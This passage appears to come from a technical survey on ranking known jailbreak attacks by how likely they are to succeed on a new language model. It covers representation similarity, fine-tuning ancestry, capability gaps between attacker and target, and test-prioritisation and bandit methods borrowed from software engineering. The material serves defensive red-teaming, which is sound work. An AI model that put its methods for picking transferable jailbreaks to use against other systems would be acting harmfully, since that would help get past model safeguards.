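If a tester estimates that 5% of 2,000 known attacks will work on a new model, the next task is to predict which 100 or so will succeed. Ranking the attacks by strength with the Rasch model, or by the most robust model each has broken, gives the same order for every new model. A better prediction has to use information about the new model, such as its internal activity, the model it descends from or its general capability.

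### Attack strength and internal similarity

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) combined an attack's strength on one model with that model's similarity to the next. The paper is the published version of their 2025 work on jailbreak strength and model similarity.

To measure an attack's strength, they sent it to the source model ten times. A judge scored each response from 0, for a safe or irrelevant answer, to 1, for a fully helpful answer to the harmful request, and the strength was the average of the ten scores. They counted an attack as a success on the target if its best score in ten tries was at least 0.5. Two scores of 0.9 and eight of 0 would therefore give an attack a strength of 0.18 on the source model, but the same scores on the target would count as a success. A single try would have been unreliable, because for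 nearly one prompt in five, the ten responses included scores of both 0 and 1.

The similarity measure doesn't involve attacks. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a list of numbers, called an internal representation. Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the representation of the last token (a word or part of a word) about 80% of the way through the layers. A tester can't meaningfully compare two models' numbers directly, because the lists can have different lengths and a given position means something different in each model. But the tester can compare which prompts each model gives similar representations.

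For every prompt, they found the k prompts with the nearest representations in each model, using k = 100. If a link is a prompt paired with one of its neighbors, the similarity of two models is

links found in both models / links found in at least one model.

This is mutual nearest-neighbor similarity. Here is an invented example with four prompts and k = 1.

| Prompt | Nearest prompt in model A | Nearest prompt in model B |
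|---|---|---|
| Pasta recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Pasta recipe | Pasta recipe |
| Poem about rain | Song about snow | Cake recipe |
| Song about snow | Poem about rain | Poem about rain |

The two models share three links. The rain poem has a different neighbor in each model, which adds two more links and brings the total to five, so the similarity is 3 / 5, or 0.6.

With k = 100, two models that share an average of n neighbors per prompt have a similarity of n / (200 − n). A similarity of 0.5 means they share about 67 of their 100 neighbors. If the models placed prompts at random, they would share about one, for a similarity of 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw a similarity above 0.5.

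### Results for 20 open models

The study tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. It applied 33 types of jailbreak to each of 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts. For each pair of models, it ranked the prompts by strength on one model, used AUROC to measure how well that ranking predicted success on the other, and averaged the two directions.

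The AUROC tended to rise with similarity. No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. High similarity is therefore good evidence that strong attacks on one model will work on the other, but low similarity is not good evidence that they will fail.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues interpret as a sign that it gets stronger with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which makes 15 pairs. Three of the six are versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, so the trend may partly reflect the difference between closely related and unrelated models.

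Ranking known attacks before a release is probably harder than this test. The 10,329 prompts include many that failed on the source model, so part of the AUROC comes from separating attacks that work from attacks that barely work anywhere. A tester's list of known attacks already excludes most of the latter. Angell and colleagues also measured similarity 80% of the way through the layers because that depth predicted transfer best, so the measure may do somewhat worse on models they didn't use to choose the depth.

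The published version also reports that persona attacks, which ask the model to play a character, transferred far more often than cipher attacks, which encode the request. Angell and colleagues suggest that attacks in natural language exploit ways of representing text that many models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. The replayed prompt injections in *CounterSteer* showed a similar gap between readable and encoded attacks.

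Capability could also explain the poor results for ciphers, since a small model may be unable to decode the request. If ciphers depend on quirks, most of the old ones will fail on a much more capable model. If they depend on capability, some that failed on small models will start to work. Testers should judge a cipher by its results on models that could decode it.

Optimized suffixes are also a special case. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2025) found that optimized attack text works by overfitting to the source model's parameters, so it transfers less well to other models. Ball and colleagues looked for features that predict when suffixes transfer anyway. Their main findings involve the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with refusing.

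### Whether similarity causes transfer

Similar models often share a developer, training data and safety methods, so a correlation doesn't show that similarity itself makes attacks transfer. To test this, Angell and colleagues made models more similar by training a student model to imitate a teacher model. The training data included the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, but none of its responses to harmful requests. It also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests, so that the student would keep refusing them.

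They did this with three pairs of models, and the two models in each pair came from different families. The largest increase in similarity was between Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 14B, from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they went from sharing about 44 neighbors in 100 to about 59. In all three pairs, attacks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher after this training. This was true whether "strong" meant a strength of at least 0.5 or at least 0.9, and it was also true for new attacks optimized against the student.

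The experiment is good evidence that imitation makes transfer more likely, even when the training data is harmless. It is weaker evidence that the similarity score measures what causes this effect. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different pattern. The 10,000 prompts used to measure similarity also came from the same collection as the training instructions, which may have exaggerated the increase. Training the student also changed which attacks counted as strong.

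Results from Gupta and colleagues suggest that internal similarity matters more for some attacks than others. They proved this in a simple setting, with two networks that give identical outputs but represent the inputs differently. Attacks on the inputs transfer between them, but attacks on the internal representations need not. In language models, attacks that directly manipulated internal representations broke the targeted models but failed on others, while attacks through ordinary inputs, such as images, could transfer. Most known attacks are ordinary inputs, which may be why Angell and colleagues found good transfer between some dissimilar models.

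Testers should find out whether the developer trained the new model on another model's answers. If so, early tests should include attacks that work on that other model, even if it belongs to a different company. This advice goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the experiment measured transfer from student to teacher, and here the new model is the student. The similarity score is the same in both directions, so transfer from teacher to student is plausible too.

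### From a ranking to a probability

An AUROC describes the quality of a ranking but doesn't give the probability that any one attack will work. A team with a good attack record can estimate probabilities by fitting a logistic regression to its past releases. Each row of data covers one attack, one source model and one later model. It contains the attack's strength s on the source, the similarity m between the two models, and whether the attack worked on the later one. A simple version is

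P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁s + b₂sm))).

The s × m term gives strength more influence when the models are similar, which is consistent with what Angell and colleagues found. The table shows the results for the invented coefficients b₀ = −3, b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 6.

| Attack strength | Similarity 0.1 | Similarity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 73% |

The team has to fit the real coefficients to its own data, and the number of models limits how well it can estimate the effect of similarity. Ten thousand attacks on three pairs of models provide only three values of m. The team should also fit a version without similarity and keep the simpler one if it predicts a held-out release equally well.

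### Models that share an ancestor

Many companies fine-tune a released chat model, training it further on examples of their own task, rather than train a model from scratch. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether fine-tuned models inherit vulnerabilities from the original. They optimized suffixes against several released chat models and tried them on versions fine-tuned for five kinds of task, including coding and math. Suffixes worked better on a fine-tuned model when they had been optimized against its original than against an unrelated model. The fine-tuned versions still refused nearly all plain harmful requests, so fine-tuning had not simply destroyed their safety training.

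Even so, many suffixes stopped working. For eight original models, the suffixes' average success rate on fine-tuned versions ranged from 9% to 40%. When Tan and colleagues optimized new suffixes directly against the fine-tuned versions, the rates ranged from 30% to 70%. Depending on the model, the original suffixes were between a third and just over half as successful as the new ones.

Researchers trained a classifier on the original model's internal activity to predict which attack prompts would still work after fine-tuning. They generated an attack prompt for each of 400 harmful requests, ran the prompts through the original model, and recorded the representation at each layer. A prompt counted as transferring if it succeeded against both the original and a given fine-tuned version. They trained the classifier on results from all but one of the fine-tuned versions and tested it on the one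 left out. The classifier was linear, meaning it multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts transfer if the total is above a threshold.

For Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose through the layers until around the 15th, then stayed at about 75% or slightly higher. This was true even when the version left out was the only one fine-tuned on math.

Whether 75% is a good result depends on how many of the prompts transferred. It would be a real improvement over always giving the same answer if half did, but if only a quarter did, always answering "no" would be just as accurate. Tan and colleagues balanced the test set for a related classifier, which predicts whether a prompt breaks the original model, but they don't report doing so for this one. In their main experiment, with 100 other requests, plain optimized suffixes from Llama 2 7B transferred 24.4% of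 the time. At that rate, always answering "no" would be 75.6% accurate. For Llama 2 13B, where 9.4% transferred, it would be 90.6%.

Another problem is that a prompt that failed on the original model is labeled as one that didn't transfer, although a tester with an attack record already knows about those failures. Suppose that 200 of the 400 prompts work on the original, and 100 of those also work on the fine-tuned version. A classifier that could only recognize which prompts work on the original would predict that all 200 of them transfer. It would be right about 100 of those and about all 200 prompts that failed on the original, for 75% accuracy, but it couldn't help the tester choose among the 200 that worked.

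The classifier probably detects something, because its accuracy improved with layer depth, while always giving the same answer would be equally accurate at every layer. But a tester needs to know its AUROC among only the prompts that broke the original model. Until someone measures that, the stronger finding is that a model's own ancestor is a better source of attacks than an unrelated model.

That finding also covers only light fine-tuning, a single pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples that took about 45 minutes on eight chips for a model with 7 billion parameters. A major release may involve far more training, and the image jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues studied weakened as training continued. Shared ancestry is therefore most useful to a company that adapts an open model, or to a developer that ships many lightly modified versions of one model.

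### The capability gap between attacker and target

For automated procedures such as PAIR, a tester can roughly predict success from the capabilities of the attacking model and the target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, with 29 targets in all, using PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP, which rewrites requests with persuasion techniques. Each procedure had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, and the success rate for each pair counted only the most successful procedure.

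They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. They converted each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and subtracted the target's log-odds from the attacker's to get the capability gap d. A positive gap means that the attacker is more capable than the target. The median curve across targets was

success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.73d − 0.79))).

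| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.98 | 71% |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | −0.98 | 8% |

The curve has the same shape as the Rasch model, but it uses benchmark scores, so a tester can apply it before attacking the new model. A curve fitted only to Qwen 2.5 targets closely matched the success rates on leading closed models from Google and OpenAI, all of which were more capable than any of the attackers.

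The method failed on four early Llama models, which were much harder to break than their scores implied. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that these models had unusually heavy safety training and excluded them from the median curve. The method may fail in the same way on a new model whose developer has worked hard on its defenses.

The evidence on how an attacker's capability affects success is better than the evidence on the target's capability. Panfilov and colleagues tried many attackers on each target, so the attacker's capability varied while the target's defenses stayed the same. Comparisons between targets are less reliable because newer models are often both more capable and better defended. In their data, excluding the four exceptions, the target's capability explained 83% of the variation in how easily the best attacker broke it. AISI found only about 10% for the models in a public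 competition. The two analyses covered different models and attackers, and Panfilov and colleagues also gave every target the same system prompt, which removed one source of variation. Because the results differ so much, a higher benchmark score alone is a weak reason to expect a new model to resist attacks.

The data is also from 2025, when the strongest attacker in the experiment scored about 62%. Much stronger open models are now available as attackers, so the same procedures can succeed more often than they did then. The formula is also very sensitive to small differences between scores near the top of the test's range. If the attacker and the target both score 90%, the predicted success rate is 31%. If the target scores 92% instead, the prediction falls to 23%, and a two-point difference could easily come from how someone ran the test.

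The curve gives one success rate for a whole procedure, so it can't rank stored prompts, but it can help testers interpret a procedure's failure. Suppose the previous release and the attacking model both scored 60%, and PAIR worked 31% of the time. If the new release scores 80%, the curve predicts that PAIR will work 8% of the time with the old attacker but 31% of the time with one that also scores 80%. A tester who reran PAIR unchanged might credit the new defenses with a drop caused by an outdated attacker. Upgrading the judge inside the procedure matters much less. With 25 tries, a more capable judge barely changed the success rate.

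Panfilov and colleagues also forecast from the curve that human red teams will become less effective, assuming a person scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. This forecast is much more speculative, because their experiments had no human attackers and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure skill at jailbreaking.

### Why scores for harmful intent don't work

Some safety filters score how harmful a prompt looks before the model answers it. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, found that ranking attacks by these scores can put them in the wrong order, so testers who run the highest-scoring prompts first may not be starting with the most dangerous ones.

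Active Attention Probing inserts a short learned sequence at a fixed place near the system prompt. It then measures how much attention the model gives that sequence as the model finishes processing the user's prompt. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text influences the processing of another. The place is fixed because a jailbreak changes the length and layout of a prompt, which could otherwise change where the measurement happens. A classifier trained on harmful and harmless prompts converts the measurements into a score from 0 to 1.

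Luo and colleagues tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with and without jailbreak templates. The templates raised the share of harmful requests that produced harmful answers from 5% to 27%. The score still distinguished harmful from harmless requests fairly well when they were in templates, though its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.803.

The score did very badly at predicting which attacks would succeed. Of the 100 harmful requests in templates, 27 succeeded and 73 failed. The AUROC for success was 0.220, meaning that a successful attack had a higher score than a failed one in only 22% of pairs. At a threshold that flagged about 6% of harmless prompts, the score flagged 31 of the failed attacks and 4 of the successful ones. A tester who ran only those 35 attacks would have succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 27% for attacks picked at random.

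One possible reason is that disguising a harmful request well both lowers the score and avoids a refusal. But the plain requests showed the same reversal, so templates can't be the whole explanation, although this evidence is limited because only five plain requests succeeded.

Testers can't fix the problem by reversing the ranking. That would have given an AUROC of 0.78 on the Llama model, but on a Mistral model the original score had an AUROC of 0.49, so neither order was better than chance. Across 23 combinations of models, attacks and judges, the score was clearly worse than chance in 12 and clearly better in none. These combinations share the same pool of requests, and Luo and colleagues estimate that they amount to only about 2.5 independent tests.

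The same internal measurements predicted success much better once the researchers trained a classifier on which attacks had succeeded instead of which requests were harmful. Its AUROC was 0.930 on requests it had not seen in training and 0.875 on a family of templates left out of training. On WildJailbreak, a more varied collection of attacks, it reached 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier based only on the words in the prompt. On the unseen requests, a simple baseline that used the success rate of each template family reached about 0.77, so a tester can get much of the benefit without access to the model's internals by trying a few attacks from each group.

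The outcome classifier's result depends on the judge. A second judge found only 14 successes where the first had found 27, and under the second judge the classifier did not clearly predict outcomes better than the template families' success rates did. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which classifiers trained on the outcomes of some kinds of attack did worse than chance on others. A team that trains such a classifier on its first results should use it only for attacks similar to ones it has already run.

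### What each predictor needs

The choice of predictor depends largely on what the tester has access to.

| Predictor | Needed from earlier models | Needed from the new model | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack strength alone | Repeated responses to each attack | Nothing | One ranking of attacks for every model |
| Strength and internal similarity | Repeated responses and weights | Weights | A ranking of stored attacks for this model |
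| Ancestry classifier | Weights of the original model and results on several fine-tuned versions | Knowledge of its ancestor | Stored prompts likely to survive fine-tuning |
| Capability gap | Benchmark score of the attacking model | Benchmark score | Success rate of an automated procedure |
| Classifier trained on outcomes | Nothing | Weights and some attack results | Success of further attacks like those already run |

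A developer has the weights of all its own models, so it can calculate how similar a new one is to each of its predecessors. It can't do this for a competitor's closed model, even if many attacks in its record came from that model. An outside tester who can only send prompts and read responses can still measure attack strength. The tester could also replace internal similarity with the map of responses from Helm and colleagues, who tested it on overall susceptibility but not on individual attacks. Before the new model is finished, a team may have only a forecast of its benchmark scores, which is enough to estimate roughly how well the team's automated procedures will do.

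Measuring internal similarity adds little work to a release because the new model only has to process 10,000 harmless prompts, without answering them. Measuring attack strength takes far more work because each source model has to generate ten responses to each of 10,329 prompts, or more than 100,000 responses, but a team can reuse those results at every later release.

For most teams, the best starting predictors are an attack's strength on a related or robust model and how well its type usually transfers. Internal similarity is worth adding where the weights are available, although the evidence for it comes from text-only models with at most 70 billion parameters. All of these studies tested jailbreaks, so for prompt injection against agents, testers have to rely mainly on the attack's type and its results against earlier models in the same agent program.

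## Choosing and ordering tests: methods from software engineering

Software engineers face the same problem as someone testing a new AI model. A large program can have thousands of tests, and running them all after every change takes too long. Engineers choose which tests to rerun (regression test selection), put them in a useful order (test prioritization), and estimate where new faults are likely to be (defect prediction). A software test that fails has found a fault, so it corresponds to an attack that succeeds.

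### Skipping tests that a change cannot affect

*A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) shows how to skip tests without missing any that could reveal a fault. The method represents the program as a graph, in which each node is a statement and each edge leads to a statement that can run next. Engineers run every test on the old version and record which edges each test follows. From this record, they can find the tests that use any given part of the program.

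After a change, the method builds a graph of the new version and follows both graphs from the start, comparing statements. Where an edge leads to different statements in the two versions, it selects every test that used that edge.

Their example is a short procedure that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests: an empty file, a file containing −1 (which should produce an error), and a file containing 1, 2 and 3 (which should give 2). A programmer adds a statement to the branch for invalid numbers and mistakenly deletes one from the branch for valid numbers. The method selects the second and third tests, because each ran a changed branch, and skips the empty file, which ran neither.

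Skipping that test is safe because it runs the same statements on the same data as before, so it must give the same result. Rothermel and Harrold's proof requires that the old version passed all the tests, that the tests are still valid, and that only the code has changed. The method doesn't always save work. For example, if the programmer adds a check at the start of the procedure, every test runs it, so the method selects all three.

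Engineers can still use this approach when they can't draw an exact map. In Python, a name may refer to any of several functions, and it is hard to tell which one without running the program. In *Names Are All You Need*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026) first link each name to everything that shares it, then remove links that look impossible or make the map grow too large. On 500 changes to 10 projects, their method skipped an average of 69.9% of test files and reduced testing time by 45.6%. It selected every affected test for 99.6% of the changes, compared with 76.6% for a method that tracks dependencies between whole files.

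### Why there is no such map for a neural network

A language model has no separate branch for role-play attacks that a tester could check for changes. An ordinary model uses nearly all its weights on every prompt, and training usually changes most of them. Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, but every token still passes through shared layers. If testers applied Rothermel and Harrold's rule to a newly trained model, they would have to rerun every attack, which would be safe but wouldn't save any work.

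Researchers have tried to replace the map with neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured it on three small language models. An ordinary set of harmful prompts already activated about 99% or more of the neurons, so the measure could hardly distinguish that set from a better one.

The condition that nothing else changes is also hard to meet, because a model's answers vary. The same attack can succeed on one try and fail on the next, even if the model is unchanged.

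The software around a model is ordinary code, however, so testers can sometimes safely skip attacks when only that software changes. For example, if a developer changes only the filter that checks finished responses, and the attack record contains the old responses, testers can run them through the new filter without calling the model again. This works for attacks that need a single response. In a longer conversation or an agent run, a blocked response changes what follows, so testers have to run the attack again.

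Similarly, a change to a mailbox tool can't affect an attack on a configuration without that tool. But the system prompt and tool descriptions are part of the model's input, so changing either could affect every attack on a configuration that includes it.

### Scoring an order

If testers can't prove that an attack is safe to skip, they can at least run it later than more promising ones. Software engineers commonly score an order by its average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. For n tests and m faults,

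APFD = 1 − (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₘ) / (nm) + 1 / (2n),

where T₁ is the position of the first test that reveals fault 1, T₂ is the same for fault 2, and so on. Here are two orders for ten attacks, of which three succeed.

| Positions of the successes | Calculation | APFD |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 | 1 − 8/30 + 1/20 | 0.78 |
| 4, 7 and 10 | 1 − 21/30 + 1/20 | 0.35 |

If only one test reveals each fault, a random order scores 0.5 on average. The best possible score is 1 − m/(2n), which is 0.85 here because three successes can't all come first. Testers should therefore use APFD to compare orders of the same list, not results from different models.

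When every successful attack counts as a separate fault, APFD contains the same information as AUROC:

AUROC = (APFD − m/(2n)) / (1 − m/n).

For the first order in the table, this gives (0.783 − 0.15) / 0.7, or 0.90. APFD therefore has the same weakness when successes are rare, and a high score doesn't mean the first tests will find anything.

APFD is more useful when a fault means a weakness that several attacks share. Suppose five of ten attacks succeed using template A, one succeeds using template B, and four fail.

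| Order | APFD if each attack is a fault | APFD if each template is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds at 1–5, B at 10 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| A succeeds at 1 and 7–10, B at 2 | 0.43 | 0.90 |

The second order finds both weaknesses in two tests, but it looks worse if every attack counts separately. Developers try to fix weaknesses rather than individual prompts, so counting by template is usually better.

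Calculating APFD requires the result of every test. A team can therefore use it to compare ranking methods on a past release it tested fully, but not to score a ranking of attacks on a new model while most are still untested. The formula also assumes that every test takes the same resources to run and that every fault is equally serious.

### Predictive test selection at Facebook

Engineers at Facebook changed the code so often that they couldn't run every test that each change might affect. Machalica and colleagues built a system that estimates how likely each test is to fail after a given change. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) lists the system's main inputs: the test's past results, the smallest number of dependencies between a changed file and the test, and facts about the changed files, such as how often they change and how many people have worked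 on them.

*Predictive test selection* reports that Facebook's system ran only a third of the tests that depended on the changed code but caught more than 99.9% of faulty changes before other engineers saw them. The system halved the cost of the computers used for testing. Its guarantee for individual test failures was lower, at just over 95%, so it could miss nearly one in 20.

The system can miss a larger share of test failures than of faulty changes because one fault often causes several tests to fail. If a change breaks three tests and the system has an independent 5% chance of missing each, it will miss all three about once in 8,000 times. Similarly, if ten versions of an attack template work on a new model, testers can skip several and still find the weakness. But if an attack is the only one of its kind in the record, skipping it means missing the weakness.

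Facebook could learn from a huge number of past changes, but a model developer may have only a dozen past releases, even if it tested thousands of attacks on each. That is enough data to estimate which attacks usually work, but not to learn reliably which changes in training make old attacks work again.

*Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) notes that ranking tests by how often they have failed works well by itself but can't identify tests that will fail for the first time. A cipher attack that no earlier model could decode has never succeeded, so this ranking would put it last even if the new model can decode it. Testers can partly correct for this by listing what the new model can do that earlier ones couldn't, such as reading images or using a new tool, and moving attacks that need those abilities up the ranking.

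### Borrowing data from other projects

Defect prediction estimates which parts of a program contain new faults, using the project's past faults and properties such as the size of each file and how often it changes. A new project has no past faults, so researchers have tried training predictors on other projects. Similarly, an outside tester with no results for a developer's earlier models has to rely on results from other developers' models.

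Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues tested this idea in 2009, starting with two web browsers. According to slides from Microsoft, a predictor trained on Firefox identified faulty parts of Internet Explorer with 76% precision and 88% recall. A predictor trained on Internet Explorer did much worse on Firefox, with 54% precision and 4% recall. They then made 622 predictions between pairs drawn from 12 projects. They counted a prediction as successful if its precision, recall and accuracy were all at least 75%. Only 21 predictions (3.4%) met this standard.

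Zimmermann and colleagues set a demanding standard. If 5% of known attacks work on a new model, a list with 20% precision would fail their test despite being four times as good as picking attacks at random. More importantly, similar products don't necessarily make good sources of data for each other, and one product's data can be useful for another even when the reverse isn't true. Transfer between robust and weak models in the Gray Swan competitions was similarly one-sided.

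A team should therefore test results from other companies' models before relying on them. It can take one of its own past releases, predict which attacks worked on it, once with those results and once without, and keep the results only if they improve the prediction.

Turhan, Menzies and colleagues, in *On the Relative Value of Cross-Company and Within-Company Data for Defect Prediction* (2009), also found few conditions in which one company could use another's data unchanged. They proposed a method that uses measurements of the code to find, for each part of the new program, the most similar parts of other companies' programs, and trains the predictor only on those. The method works without data on faults in the new program.

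The equivalent for attacks is to select similar models, since testers can try the same attack on every model. For example, if a record covers 20 models, testers could compare their responses with the new model's to find the five most like it.

| Attack | Worked on all earlier models | Worked on the five most similar |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 20 | 4 of 5 |
| B | 12 of 20 | 1 of 5 |

Attack B looks better on the full record, but attack A looks better on the similar models. Five results are too few to rely on alone, so a sensible estimate would give the similar models extra weight and still use the other 15.

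In later comparisons of methods for borrowing data, Turhan and colleagues' approach ranked among the best, but predictions still seldom reached 75% on all three measures. Ranking parts of a program by size did at least as well as most of the more elaborate methods. Testers should likewise compare any method for ranking attacks with a simple one, such as ordering attacks by how many earlier models they broke.

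### Ranking groups of tests after a model change

In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) adapted test prioritization to systems built on language models. Their method looks for groups of tests whose results got worse after a change to the model or its prompt. They tested it on a coding agent that repairs software, using 500 real bugs from a public benchmark, but did not test it on safety.

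A search program uses the old version's results and logs to divide the tests into groups of 5 to 19. Within each group, the agent got the same result on nearly every test and behaved similarly. The program measures behavior with ten signals, such as the share of steps in which the agent checked its repair. The tester then runs one to four tests from each group on the new version. A predictor trained on other changes uses the results to estimate whether the agent got worse on each group, and the method ranks the groups by that estimate and by how much the agent's behavior changed.

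In the table, the scores measure how quickly each order finds the groups that got worse, and higher is better.

| Change | Bugs fixed, before and after | Groups that got worse | Random order | CASPER, 1 test per group | CASPER, 4 tests per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4%, 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4%, 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
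| First prompt change | 56.4%, 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8%, 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

After every change, some groups got worse, even when the overall result improved by almost 25 percentage points, so the average hid regressions here too.

The advantage over random order is probably smaller than it looks. A tester who runs four tests from each of 52 groups has run 208 of the 500 tests before getting a ranking. Muse and colleagues also tried 12 versions of the method and reported the best one for each change, choosing and scoring it on the same data. For the two Claude models, with three tests per group, the worst version scored 0.37, below random order.

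Random order is also too easy to beat here. Within a group, the agent had nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded, and a group it had failed completely couldn't get worse. A tester could therefore beat random order without running anything, by starting with the groups in which the agent had done well. Muse and colleagues didn't compare their method with this rule.

Like the predictors in cross-project defect prediction, this one did worse outside the setting it was trained on. When Muse and colleagues trained and tested it on the same change, its AUROC for recognizing groups that got worse was between 0.90 and 0.96. On changes left out of training, it fell to between 0.78 and 0.89. The lowest figure was for the change between the two Claude models, the only one that didn't start from Devstral.

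A red team could reuse the plan of running a few attacks from each group and then ordering the groups by the results. It would need different signals, because many of the existing ones concern files and software tests. CASPER looks for results that have changed, but a red team should rank groups by their expected success on the new model, because an attack group that worked on the old model and still works is as much of a problem as one that has only started working.

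### Measuring what a set of jailbreaks covers

Wei and colleagues did test their method on safety. Neuron coverage includes much activity unrelated to harm, so they replaced it with six measures based on how a model represents harmful requests. They ran 100 harmful prompts through the model and found the 64 directions along which its internal representations of those prompts varied most. The simplest measure is the share of these directions along which at least one prompt in a test set scores above a threshold.

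Suppose there are four directions. Prompt A scores highly on the first and second, as does prompt B, a rewording of A. Prompt C scores highly on the third. A alone covers 50% of the directions. Adding B doesn't change that, while adding C raises it to 75%.

Wei and colleagues checked the measures by adding different kinds of prompts to a set of harmful requests. The table shows the average increase in coverage across three models with about 7 billion parameters each, using one of the study's two collections of harmful requests.

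| Added prompts | RACC, average of six measures | Neuron coverage, average of five measures |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| Rewordings of existing requests | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| Harmless requests | 0.8% | 21.6% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% |

Neuron coverage rose most when harmless requests were added, even though they are useless for this kind of test. Harmless requests added almost nothing to RACC's coverage score, but successful jailbreaks raised it only slightly more than other harmful requests did. RACC seems more useful for filtering out useless tests than for finding the strongest ones.

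RACC's results as a ranking method fit that description. In a pool where half the prompts were rewordings or harmless requests, about 70% of the prompts in the first half of RACC's ranking were useful, compared with 25% for neuron coverage. In another pool, where 70% of the prompts were failed jailbreak attempts, the first half of RACC's ranking contained an average of 110 to 115 successful attacks, depending on the version, compared with 89 for neuron coverage. It also covered about 37 or 38 of the 44 categories of harm, compared with 33 for neuron coverage.

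Wei and colleagues compared these rankings with neuron coverage but not with the attacks' success on earlier models, which is the comparison a tester would need. They also didn't test whether a ranking made on one version of a model works on the next. Luo and colleagues found that a score for harmful intent can put successful attacks near the bottom of a list. This gives some reason for caution about RACC, because its directions also come from harmful prompts, although it rewards prompts for adding something new rather than for looking harmful.

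Testers with access to the model's internals could reasonably use RACC to remove near-duplicates from a large attack record. The 100 initial prompts need to include every kind of harm the team cares about. When Wei and colleagues built the directions from two kinds of harm and tested prompts about two others, coverage was 25% lower than for the same number of prompts about the original two. A team using such a measure could discard useful attacks because their subject was missing from the initial prompts.

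### Selection methods on a new kind of model

Researchers used image classifiers to develop many methods of selecting tests for neural networks. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) checked whether the findings from image classifiers also held for language models that classify computer code. They applied 13 selection methods to 17 models, with tasks such as deciding whether code has a security flaw. They were looking for wrong labels, not testing whether the models were safe from attack.

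Only some of the earlier findings held, and the results varied considerably between tasks and models. Measures of the model's uncertainty were good at finding errors early, while measures of its internal representations gave more reliable estimates of overall accuracy. Attack testers likewise want to find working attacks quickly and to estimate susceptibility.

The finding about uncertainty may not apply to jailbreaks. A classifier that gives its answer a 51% probability is more likely to be wrong than one that gives it 99%, but a language model can assign high probability to every word of a harmful response. Asgari and colleagues excluded models that generate text, partly because these uncertainty measures don't carry over to them directly. Before adopting a selection method that worked on another kind of model, a team should try it on an earlier release of its own model.

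### Learning the order during testing

A bandit method updates the order of tests after every result, whereas the other methods produce most of their ranking before the main tests begin. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to divide their money between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. A red team faces the same choice among attack groups when it decides which tests to run next.

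Thompson sampling is a common way to make this choice. It keeps a probability distribution over each group's success rate, draws one random value from each distribution, and runs an attack from the group with the highest value. It then uses the result to update that group's distribution.

Suppose every group starts with the Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 4, which has a mean of 20%. In group A, 3 of 10 attacks have worked, so the estimated success rate is 4/15, or 27%. In group B, neither of 2 attacks has worked, so the estimate is 1/7, or 14%. B's draw will still be higher than A's 21% of the time, because two failures are weak evidence about the group. If B's next eight attacks also fail while A's results stay the same, that chance falls to 5%. The method therefore tests B less and less often as failures accumulate, but never rules it out.

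*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate bandit on jailbreaks, so its results are direct evidence about safety testing. The requests and tactics came from a public collection of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics. In each trial, the bandit scored 500 random combinations of a request and tactics and chose the highest-scoring one. An attacking model turned the combination into a prompt, and a judge model decided whether the target's response was unsafe. The bandit was a small neural network that received a numerical representation of each text's meaning, so a success also raised the scores of similar combinations. Once a combination had succeeded, the bandit couldn't choose it again.

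The table gives attack success rates over 10,000 trials. One version of the bandit explored more, and the other concentrated on what had already worked.

| Target | Random combinations | Bandit that explored more | Bandit that explored less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Llama-3-70B | 9% | 16% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% | 25% | 56% |

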